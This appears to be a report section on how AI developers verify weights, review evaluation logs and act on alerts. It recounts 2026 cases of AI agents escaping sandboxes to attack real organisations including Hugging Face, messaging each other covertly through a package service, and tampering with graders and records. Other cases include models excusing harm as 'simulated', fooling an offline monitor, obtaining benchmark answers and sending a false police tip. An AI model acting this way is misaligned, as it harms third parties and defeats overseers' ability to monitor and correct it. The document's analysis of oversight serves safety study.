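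The Maven figures suggest that few users check signatures, though the study did not measure this. A user who rejected every package with an invalid signature would have turned away roughly a quarter of the signed files. If many users had done so, publishers would presumably have heard complaints and repaired their keys. Some of the invalid signatures may have been valid when new, because the researchers counted a key as expired if it had lapsed by the time they looked. But among files whose keys eventually expired, authors had signed 16.8% after the expiry date, so those signatures were never valid.

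### Automatic comparison

Far more than 0.05% of downloads get some kind of integrity check, so these figures might seem to exaggerate the problem. Download tools already compare hashes automatically. Git's extension for large files, which many people use to fetch models, identifies each file by its SHA-256 hash and checks the hash on arrival. Docker users can request an image by its hash, and pip, the standard installer for Python packages, has a mode that rejects files whose hashes differ from a list.

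Comparing hashes after a download probably catches nearly all damaged transfers. The check is also exercised in ordinary use, since a bad connection occasionally corrupts a file and the tool reports it. But Git takes the expected hash from the same repository as the model, so if an intruder takes over the publisher's account and uploads altered weights, the repository lists the hash of the altered weights and the comparison passes. Docker says that its image hashes likewise guarantee the content a user asked for but do not prove who published it. A comparison on arrival also cannot detect later changes to the file on the user's disk.

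Hubs run other automatic checks that users could mistake for verification. Siddiq and colleagues examined the documentation of five model hubs and found that only Hugging Face automatically scans uploads for malware and other known threats. Of the other four, one has maintainers review each contribution and three document no automated scanning. A scan for malicious code would not reveal that someone had changed the weights to alter the model's behaviour. Hugging Face also gives badges to verified organisations, but a badge only confirms who owns the account. The study recommends that hubs make integrity and provenance checks mandatory.

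### Copies that no signature covers

Instead of the files a developer signed, many people run a quantized copy, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that a large model fits on an ordinary computer. Quantizing changes nearly every byte, so the copy's hash cannot match the original's. The person who made the copy can sign it, but that signature shows only who made it, not whether it is a faithful conversion of the original.

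To verify a converted copy of a model's weights, someone would have to repeat the conversion and compare the results. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a common format for quantized copies. Of the 198 that contained usable files, none recorded enough about the conversion for someone else to repeat it exactly. The original weights and calibration data were probably available for up to 148 of them, but all 198 lacked a record of the computing environment, which the file format has no field for.

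The environment can affect the converted file because builds round differently. When calculating a × b + c, some round after the multiplication and again after the addition, while others round only once at the end. Near a tie, this difference can change the scale the converter chooses for a block of weights, and therefore the stored numbers. Two honest people can produce different files from the same inputs, so a mismatched hash doesn't prove tampering.

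A check that accepts small differences instead of requiring an exact match can miss changes to the weights. Liu and Tsai found that small random changes to up to about 0.2% of the weights could fall within the honest variation they measured, and that a targeted change evaded their statistical test altogether.

The files may still be reproducible despite the zero. In a trial with eight files from four repositories, the published information alone was enough to reproduce one. After Liu and Tsai supplied two missing details, the rounding setting and the precision used for each part of the model, seven of the eight matched exactly on a common type of processor. Fixing the rounding setting made no measurable difference to the quality of the one model they tested. The gap therefore comes mostly from incomplete record-keeping and would take little effort to close.

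### The model being served

People who use a model over the internet have no file to hash and can judge only its answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared responses from commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with responses to the same prompts from the weights Meta had released, and tested statistically whether the two sets could plausibly have come from the same source. Eleven of 31 services differed from the reference. The test could not show whether a provider had quantized the model to save money or changed it in some other way. The result describes services from 2024 and is weak evidence about current ones.

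The method needs a trustworthy reference. For models with public weights, any outsider with enough computing power can produce one. For closed models, only the developer can, by running the approved checkpoint separately. Comparing its answers with those of the public service could reveal that a server had loaded the wrong checkpoint. The comparison would probably miss a backdoor, which leaves a model's behaviour normal until a particular trigger appears in the input, because ordinary prompts would not contain the trigger. A hash check at loading would detect a backdoor added after the weights were signed.

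Some newer signatures cover a model's actions, such as tool calls, in which the model asks another program to run a search or edit a file. *Beyond Training*, a 2026 survey of possible rules for AI systems in use, found that two of four major vendors, Anthropic and Google, sign these calls so that their platforms can later confirm which model made a call and that nobody has altered it. OpenAI checks the structure of calls without signing them, and Amazon's Bedrock service keeps logs but doesn't sign each call. The signatures let a provider recognise its own records, but an outsider can't use them to independently verify where a call came from. If a provider loaded the wrong weights under the right name, the signature would presumably still carry the right name.

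Hardware could provide stronger evidence of which weights a server has loaded. In the design by Spoczynski and Melara, a protected part of the server would hash the weights and sign a statement identifying them, so customers would not have to rely on the operator's word. Their prototype hashes models on current GPUs, but the hardware-signed statement depends on a secure link between processor and GPU that they listed as a future capability in 2025.

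Developers disclose little about checking their own weights. Google's announcement recommends verification before any use, and NVIDIA explains how its customers can verify a download. Neither source covers whether the company checks the weights each time its own servers load them, or what happens when a check fails. No leading AI developer appears to have published how many of these checks it runs, how many have failed, or the results of any test in which it deliberately gave a server an altered file. Some may run these checks routinely and keep the details private for security reasons, but a count of checks and failures would be of little help to an attacker.

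## Evaluation logs that are stored but not read or re-run

Evaluation logs, like hashes, are easy to keep but protect nobody until someone uses them. Logs take much more work to use than hashes, because a transcript can record a day or more of a model's activity, and the reader has to judge whether the model did anything wrong. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that its stored transcripts recorded attacks by its own Claude models on real organisations. One of those transcripts had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

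### Four uses of a log

An evaluation usually ends in a score, such as the share of tasks a model completed. The score comes from a grader, a program or another model that checks each result. If the developer also keeps the full transcript, people can use it in four ways.

| Use | What someone does | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Goes through the record of a run | Broken tasks, cheating, actions outside the permitted scope | Whether the same thing would happen again |
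| Scoring again | Applies a new or corrected grader to the same record | Faulty grading, incidents that an earlier monitor missed | Faults in the run itself |
| Replaying | Runs the model again from the start or from a chosen point | Results that depended on chance, wrong explanations of an action | Mistakes in the original set-up |
| Reproducing independently | Rebuilds the evaluation elsewhere and runs it | Mistakes in the original code, environment and assumptions | Flaws in the question that both teams set out to answer |

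If a grader expects the answer "0.5" and rejects "1/2", someone can fix the grader and rescore the stored answers in minutes, without rerunning the model. If the task's files were missing, fixing the grader would not help, because the model never had a fair attempt, but a person reading the transcript would probably see the error messages. All four uses assume that the record is accurate, and METR has found that AI agents altered some records themselves.

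Replaying a transcript can overturn a conclusion that seemed clear from reading it. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that one of its internal research models had stopped attacking a company's system after identifying the target as real. In September, Anthropic restarted that model many times from the same point in the transcript, and it stopped in only about 5.5% of the replays. The original stop may therefore have been luck, which makes it poor evidence that newer models behave better.

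Researchers can also edit the transcript before a replay to test what caused an action. Another model, Claude Mythos 5, had repeatedly written that the internet it was using was simulated, and in July Anthropic took this to be what the model believed. For the September study, researchers went back to the point where the model was about to commit to a harmful plan and added signs that the internet was real. The model then said the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the sandbox in about 45%, the same as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from carrying out the original plan. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model wrote.

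### Why exact replay is hard

These replays showed how often a behaviour recurred. An exact replay, which would produce the same transcript again, is much harder.

Random sampling is one obstacle to re-running an evaluation. A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it calculates probabilities for the possible next tokens, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the service supports it, storing the number that started the random generator makes it possible to repeat the same draws later. Always picking the most likely token would avoid the random draws, but it could also change the behaviour being tested.

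Two servers can produce different outputs even with the same random draws. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on the chip, the software version and how many other requests the server is handling. The difference rarely matters, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one comes next, and that changes the text that later tokens are based on. Claude Mythos 5 took about 1,880 actions in its incident. If each action had a one in a thousand chance of coming out differently, about 15% of replays would match the original to the end.

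The websites and services a model used during a run also change afterwards. PyPI, for example, took less than an hour to remove a malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 had published. A researcher can feed the stored responses back to the model instead of contacting live systems, but this works only until the model does something the log has no response for. Replaying an incident faithfully on the open internet would also repeat the attack. Anthropic therefore had a Claude model simulate the responses, but it cautions that the simulation cannot perfectly reproduce the original environment. Starting a replay partway through a transcript adds another distortion, since the model may continue misbehaving partly because the transcript already contains misbehaviour.

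After a developer retires a model, outsiders can still read and rescore its logs, but they cannot replay the runs unless the developer has kept the checkpoint and gives them access. Running a newer model from the same point shows only how the newer model would behave. Anthropic has published the transcript of the Claude Mythos 5 incident and has signed an agreement giving METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks.

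### The July review

After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic responded by searching the logs of its own past cybersecurity evaluations for signs that Claude had reached the internet. It began the search on 23 July, stopped all cybersecurity evaluations that day, and had identified three incidents by the next day.

The review covered 141,006 runs. Six of them had led to unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, four of them at the same organisation. In each run, the model's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but the faulty environment let it reach real systems instead. The most serious effect Anthropic identified was access to a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data. The earliest of these runs dated from April, so evidence of an attack had been in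 storage for about three months. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by the time of its report, and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic acknowledged that it and its testing partner could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. In August, Anthropic said it had monitored some high-risk evaluations, including in real time, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterward.

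The search took about a day to find the incidents, so the effort required is a weak explanation for why nobody had done it earlier. Both companies mistakenly believed the evaluations had no internet access. That belief made the evaluations dangerous, and it is probably also why nobody had thought to look for internet access in the logs.

### What a sample can find

A sample of transcripts would very likely have missed these runs. If a reviewer reads a random fraction f of all runs and recognises every bad run they read, the chance of missing all k bad runs is about (1 − f)^k. With six bad runs and a 1% sample, this is 0.99^6, or 94%.

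To have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad run, the reviewer must read a fraction f of the runs such that (1 − f)^6 = 0.05, which gives f = 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or about 39%. One bad run might be enough to start a wider search, but finding all three incidents takes far more reading because two of them consisted of a single run each.

| Share read | Runs read | Chance of finding at least one bad run | Chance of finding all three incidents |
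|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,410 | 6% | 0.0004% |
| 10% | 14,100 | 47% | 0.3% |
| 39% | 55,000 | 95% | 13% |
| 97.5% | 137,500 | Almost 100% | 95% |

A set of logs can contain bad runs even when a random sample of them shows none. If reviewers find none in 1,410 random transcripts, the rule of three puts a 95% upper bound of about 0.2% on the share of bad runs, or about 300 out of 141,006.

Small samples are much better for finding common faults than rare ones. If a broken task or a faulty grader affects 5% of runs, reading 60 random transcripts gives a 95% chance of finding at least one affected run. A developer that reads a small sample of its logs may therefore learn a lot about the quality of its evaluations but almost nothing about rare, serious incidents.

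### The September review

A transcript review can miss incidents if its list of transcripts is incomplete. In July, Anthropic relied on an AI agent's search to find the relevant transcripts quickly. The search missed a set from runs that also had internet access, so these were not among the 141,006 transcripts in the review. Staff discovered the omission in August while gathering transcripts for METR. The missing set included a fourth incident, a January 2026 run by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. This raised the total to seven runs and moved the earliest incident from April to January.

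Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including records from training and from many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

The search found all four known incidents again, which was a useful check. But by the formula for passed tests, four successes are compatible with a search that misses up to 53% of such incidents. The cases were also not independent, because all four came from environments built by the same partner, and Anthropic already knew about them when it ran the search. The review is good evidence that there are not many similar incidents, but weaker evidence that none remain.

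The stored transcripts also let Anthropic test whether its monitors would have caught the first three incidents, again by scoring the transcripts, but with a monitor as the grader.

| Monitor | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block cyberattacks on public products | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
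| Auto mode, which vets a coding agent's actions | Blocked 66% of actions | Blocked 55% of actions | Blocked 7% of actions |
| Offline monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% of actions | Would have flagged the incident |

The cyberattack classifiers' perfect record is less impressive than it looks. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, while the model was reading its instructions, probably because the instructions described an offensive exercise. They would presumably have triggered on harmless runs of the same exercise too, and Anthropic does not use them in cybersecurity evaluations because they flag so much. Anthropic also found that its new real-time monitors reliably catch these behaviours, but it built them after the July incidents to stop models from escaping test environments.

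The offline monitor's result is more worrying because the monitor would probably have missed the incident that concerned Anthropic most. Anthropic designed it mainly to detect sabotage, but also to catch unusually reckless actions like these. The monitor had accepted Claude Mythos 5's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. When researchers removed that reasoning, leaving only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

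Anthropic also found milder warning signs in its training records. In about one in 4,000 of Claude Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated, which was true because the websites and applications were mock-ups. The company had already fixed or removed many of the tasks involved, mostly through routine monitoring. But until it investigated the incidents, it had not closely tracked the model's wider tendency to reason towards convenient conclusions, or measured it across training runs. Earlier measurement probably would not have predicted the attacks, because Anthropic found no clear link between the mild cases and the severe one.

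### The October report

The earlier searches focused on models that had reached the internet when they should not have. A model can also do harm in an evaluation that gives it internet access on purpose. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, reached restricted data, or got around limits on its web tool. Some involved websites of US government agencies. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal effects and were much less severe than the earlier attacks, so they do not contradict the September result.

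On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on an assignment to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it submitted an invented witness statement through a Philadelphia police form. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive", but did not rule out sending forms.

According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police, who had not known about the tip, then found that it had gone to spam and never reached homicide investigators. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

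To find this, someone had to read the transcript, or have a program read it, and check broadly for anything the model should not have done. A search for web addresses would not have made the run stand out, because any run of that task would contain them. Anthropic's July review began only five days after the tip, but it covered cybersecurity evaluations, and this was not one. Verifying that a sandbox was closed would not have prevented what happened, since the task required live web pages.

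Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations. Under the condition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic must confirm that its monitoring measures "reliably catch behaviors like these" before restoring access, so installing the monitors would not be enough.

### Log reading in published benchmarks

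A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models, and the published score is usually the number of tasks a model passed. An agent can get the same score by finding the answer key as by solving the problems, so someone has to read the logs to tell which it did.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000. Inspecting the logs with help from language models revealed that some agents had searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task, and others had misused credit cards in flight-booking exercises. A correct answer from an agent that searched for the benchmark could therefore overstate its ability, and an agent could complete a booking while behaving in a way no customer would accept.

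SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each of which asks an agent to fix a real software bug. In September 2025, researchers at Meta reported that the copies of the software given to agents still contained changes that programmers had saved after the bug appeared. These changes could include the fix, and transcripts showed that some agents had looked at them. Each task solved this way would add 0.2 percentage points to a score. The benchmark's maintainers then removed the later changes from the environments. Rerunning the graders would not have exposed the leak, because a copied fix passes the same tests as an original one.

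In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a benchmark about finding facts on the web, and had obtained the answers. This happened on two of 1,266 problems, which could change the score by at most 0.16 percentage points. A developer interested only in the ranking could ignore so small a change, but the two cases are important to a developer that wants to know whether the model can recognise a test and get around it.

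Reading transcripts can also change how a result should be interpreted. After the July incidents, Anthropic built a simulated exercise with no permitted solution and ran it 150 times for each model. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. A review of the flagged transcripts found that the model had treated something as fake in every harmful run. In 76% of its harmful runs, Claude Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated, and in the other 24% it treated the computer systems as real but the people as bots or actors. The environment was in fact a simulation, so the 82% figure cannot be used to estimate how often the model would cause harm in the real world.

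### Human and automated readers

People cannot read every transcript. At ten minutes each, the 141,006 runs in the July review would take one person about 13 years of full-time work, and the 9.2 million transcripts in the second stage of the September review would take about 850 years. Ten minutes is also too low an estimate for the runs that mattered most, those in the four incidents, which each lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic had a similar problem in spring 2026, when its automated checks were flagging faulty training tasks faster than staff could judge and repair them.

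People can't read every transcript, but that doesn't justify leaving logs unread, because a filter can choose which ones they read. If they read a random 1.9% of transcripts, they have a 1.9% chance of seeing any particular bad run. If a filter selects the same number of transcripts but catches nine out of ten bad runs, the chance is 90%. People can then read the few cases that remain after an automated review, along with a small random sample to look for common faults the filter wasn't designed to catch.

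A more serious problem is that automated readers miss things, as Anthropic's July search and its offline monitor both did. Replacing them with people would not solve this, since Anthropic's human reviewers also wrongly dismissed some correct flags. The offline monitor has no single obvious fix either. Hiding the model's reasoning from the monitor would have helped it catch the Claude Mythos 5 incident, but it caught the incident involving the internal research model largely because that model had described the harm in its reasoning. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and investigating a flag from either, would probably have caught both incidents, but it would also produce more false alarms for people to check.

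A developer that relies on automated readers needs to know how often they miss a bad run, and randomly checking unflagged transcripts is a poor way to find out. If a person read 300 of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first scan in September left unflagged and found nothing wrong, up to 1% of the unflagged transcripts, or 4.7 million, could still be bad. Planting 300 varied examples of misconduct would be far more informative. If the automated reader caught all of them, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate for that kind of misconduct would be about 1%. The examples would need to include runs in which the model gives a plausible excuse, since the offline monitor might have passed a test containing only runs in which the model admitted what it was doing.

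## Alerts and reporting channels that lead to no action

When an automated reader flags misconduct in a transcript, the flag protects people only if it reaches someone who judges it correctly and someone with authority then acts. An employee's warning or an incident report to a government depends on the same steps. A company has exercised a reporting channel only when a signal that calls for action has gone through every step, from someone or something noticing the problem to someone acting on it.

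If each of the four steps works nine times in ten, the whole chain works about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). A test alert sent to an engineer's phone checks at most the first two steps. It doesn't show whether the engineer would recognise a real case or have permission to stop the run.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's alert and reporting chain was needed several times between May and July 2026. The models involved were working as agents, able to run programs and use tools, in research environments that were supposed to restrict internet access. They shared an internal service that supplied software packages, and agents found ways to use it to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. The most serious events happened during ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI gave dates for the main events in a technical report that August.

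| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Reached the internet | An internal team noticed |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network, which set off an alert | On-call staff investigated and let the run continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the package service, which crashed | Responders took the service offline and rebuilt it with some routes closed |
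| 7 July | | Cyber evaluations resumed |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | No recorded response |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No recorded response |
| 19 July | Misused internal accounts, which set off an alert | Responders began stopping the evaluation |
| 29 July | | Staff shut down the last related checkpoint they had found |

The team that noticed the internet access in May also saw agents using the message board. OpenAI's report does not specify whom the team told. Six weeks later, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the board or understand its significance.

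On 27 June the alert reached staff, who correctly traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. They advised that the run did not need to be stopped. In their defence, an evaluation of hacking ability is supposed to produce hacking, and there was no reason for the tool to distinguish an attack on the assigned target from an attack on the company. But the staff knew that the agents were using a route nobody intended. If they had also known about the internet access in May, they might have decided differently.

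Outsiders cannot properly assess that decision because OpenAI has not published its reasons. Mowshowitz (2026) criticised OpenAI's report in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* for including essentially none of the employees' reasoning. The independent review by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, could not supply them because OpenAI had asked the reviewers to cover only 7–13 July.

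The outage in July prompted a partial intervention. Responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the package service. They revoked credentials, blocked the routes they knew about and reported a flaw to the service's maker. By 00:06 UTC on 8 July, at most about a day after evaluations resumed, agents had reached the internet by another route. They built a new message board that afternoon.

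The repair closed the agents' way in but didn't address why they were trying to get in. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's version of ExploitGym, and some of those may be impossible. These were 22% of all the tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Checking for unsolvable tasks before restarting would have removed some of the pressure to look for a way out. OpenAI was treating the problem mainly as one of security, and in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* it acknowledges that it initially understood even the later breach that way. A responder who also sees a model pursuing its task by forbidden means will ask whether the model should keep running, in addition to patching the security flaw.

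Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from controlling one server process to having administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed its agent's activity only after someone had notified the FBI.

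The alert that finally started the response came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. It concerned activity inside OpenAI's own systems and did not mention Hugging Face. Responders did not begin stopping the ExploitGym runs until 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, and gained control of part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure.

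On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and the two companies realised they were investigating the same attack. OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym from starting, cut off the research environment's network access and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. It disclosed the incident on 21 July. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving the unreleased research model's family was shut down, and two days later the company stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. The report of a complete shutdown was wrong, but nobody noticed for six days, until staff identified one more checkpoint from the family, which had little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July.

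OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The company had more than six weeks to act between the May sighting and the breach, and two weeks between the June alert and the breach.

### Would the new monitoring have prevented it?

OpenAI has since expanded a system in which models monitor the reasoning and actions of other models and alert staff to signs of misconduct. The company says the current system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

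Agents reached the internet about three days before they first extracted data from a Hugging Face server, so a day's warning was plausible even if a monitor reacted well after the first connection. There was also plenty to notice. METR and Redwood identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages on the board, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI found that the models reasoned very explicitly when they tried to deceive the automated graders, and that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs its monitors read.

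OpenAI has published much less about the test behind the claim. Its report omits how many transcripts the monitor read, how many harmless runs it would also have flagged, and whether engineers had adjusted it after studying this incident. If they had, catching the incident again would be weak evidence that it could catch the next one. Even without adjustment, one success would rule out only miss rates above 95%, by the formula for passed tests. Reading a model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor, as happened when Anthropic's offline monitor accepted a model's excuse that its surroundings were simulated.

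The coverage of this monitoring is also uncertain. Before the incident, OpenAI had focused it on employees' use of coding agents rather than on training and evaluation. In August the company was still extending it, aiming to cover all work in which a model has access to tools.

The larger doubt is whether OpenAI's staff would have acted on a page. They had already received a signal two weeks before the breach, understood much of it and let the run continue, so an earlier page would have helped only if they had judged it differently. Under a new rule, staff should pause an activity unless they can conclusively dismiss the flag within 30 minutes, which addresses that judgement more directly than a better monitor does. OpenAI also plans to define which behaviours require escalation, which teams must take part and who may halt a run. These changes are sensible responses to the steps that failed,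 but several were still plans in August.

The claim is therefore credible as a statement about detection. It is not evidence that OpenAI would have prevented the breach.

### Flags that reviewers dismiss

Anthropic has found the same weakness in a slower process. Its automated monitors check training environments (the tasks and simulated surroundings in which a model learns) and flag those that a model can cheat in or cannot complete honestly. Reviewers wrongly dismissed some of these flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training.

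Those dismissals are more serious because faulty environments were common. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped changes to its production training environments for roughly a month while it rebuilt the system. During that time it flagged over 10% of the environments in use, for problems ranging from cheating to broken tasks, and reinstated them only after repairs. When faults are that common, a reviewer should expect many flags to be right.

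Suppose a monitor catches 80% of faulty cases and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. If it checks 1,000 environments, 100 of them faulty, it raises 80 correct flags and 45 false ones, so 64% of its flags are correct. If it checks a million transcripts, 100 of which record serious misconduct, it raises 80 correct flags and about 50,000 false ones, so only about one flag in 600 is correct.

A reviewer who spends most days on the transcripts would reasonably learn that flags are nearly always false. Dismissing flags out of habit would do great damage among the environments, and it would also be dangerous among the transcripts, because the rare correct flag may be the one that matters most. Reviewers can't realistically take every flag seriously when 50,000 are false. The monitor first has to become more precise, or a second automated check has to remove most of the false alarms before people see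 them.

Reviewers may never learn that they wrongly dismissed a flag, although they hear from colleagues within hours if they wrongly stop a training run. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing flags and working with environment owners to improve precision. It has not published how many dismissals were wrong. A second reviewer could estimate this number by judging a random sample of dismissed flags without seeing the first decision.

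### Warnings from employees

People can notice problems that no monitor was built to detect, including the absence of a monitor. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives because they worried that the company was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during tests. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) is based partly on those emails.

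OpenAI employees noticed a problem and told executives who had the authority to fix it. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to the passage quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). The employees said the company added no security protocols. The newspaper described the warning as "ignored". The executives did answer, but they addressed the schedule rather than whether the employees were right. OpenAI later accepted in its own report that monitoring of research work needed to expand.

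Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that staff had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board even before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, according to five people familiar with the matter. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. These are the recollections of unnamed people, and staff whose concerns were quickly addressed would have had less reason to talk to a reporter. The emails about monitoring are stronger evidence because reporters saw them.

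OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the company takes every safety report and concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the newspaper's article. No one disputes that these channels exist, but OpenAI could show that they work by publishing how many concerns it received in a year, how long it took to answer them and how many led to a change. No leading AI developer appears to publish all three figures.

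California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to provide an internal channel through which certain employees can anonymously report serious dangers or violations of the law. The company must update the person who made the report every month on the investigation and on what it has done in response. It must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. The monthly updates are useful because an employee who keeps hearing that nothing has happened can tell that the channel is not working, whereas most reporting systems leave employees unsure.

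However, the provision covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the package service and notices strange files in it might not qualify. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report suspected lawbreaking, but poor monitoring of an internal test may not break any law.

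### Reports to authorities

Under California's SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to the statute text on CounselStack, a legal database.

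Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the initial report, including two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health or property.

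Neither law clearly covered the OpenAI hack, the best-known incident of 2026. SB 53 limits critical safety incidents mainly to those that involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, along with some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The law did not cover the hack, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The governor had vetoed a broader bill before signing SB 53, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, says its failure to cover the hack was a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the incident, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

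In Europe, the duties begin when a developer places a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the research model that did most of the work. The duties may still apply, because GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and OpenAI has since sold access to it. But a rule that depends on release poorly suits a risk that arises in testing, when developers often switch off the safeguards that the public version has.

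A legal deadline also doesn't shorten the slowest step, discovering the incident, because it runs from the moment the developer makes that discovery. A developer that never reads its logs could therefore comply without ever filing a report. Agents began extracting data from Hugging Face on 11 July, and OpenAI found evidence of its involvement on 20 July. Anthropic's earliest known incident happened in January and came to light in August. If SB 53 had covered that incident, a report in late August, seven months after the event, would have been on time.

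Nobody can yet tell from official figures how much companies use these channels. California's first annual report on the incidents it has reviewed is due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The EU's AI Office does not appear to have published a count either. New York and Illinois have also passed laws that include incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) expects that the way California applies its law will influence other governments.

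### What an empty inbox means

If the first Californian report lists no incidents, some may still have gone unreported, as happened in US hospitals. In 2012 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services published *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*. Reviewers had identified cases of harm among Medicare patients from their medical records. The inspectors then asked the hospitals which of those cases appeared in their own reporting systems, and estimated that staff had reported only 14%. Staff had missed most of the others because they did not think the events were something they needed to report.

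Suppose incidents occur at random, with an average of N a year, and people report each one with probability r, independently of the others. The number of reports then averages rN, and the chance of a year without any is e^(−rN). With r = 14% and an average of 20 incidents, that is e^(−2.8), or 6%. With an average of five it is 50%. (For exactly 20 or exactly five incidents, the figures are 5% and 47%.)

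If a fraction r of incidents gets reported, the rule of three puts a 95% upper bound of about 3/r on the average number of incidents per year after a year without reports. At r = 14%, the bound is about 21, so a year without reports is compatible with an incident every two or three weeks.

Few reports sometimes mean few incidents, and a quiet year does not by itself prove a cover-up. How strongly a lack of reports suggests a lack of incidents depends on the share of incidents that people report.

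| Average incidents a year | Share reported | Chance of a year without reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 45% |
| 5 | 14% | 50% |
| 20 | 80% | 0.00001% |
| 20 | 14% | 6% |
| 20 | 1% | 82% |

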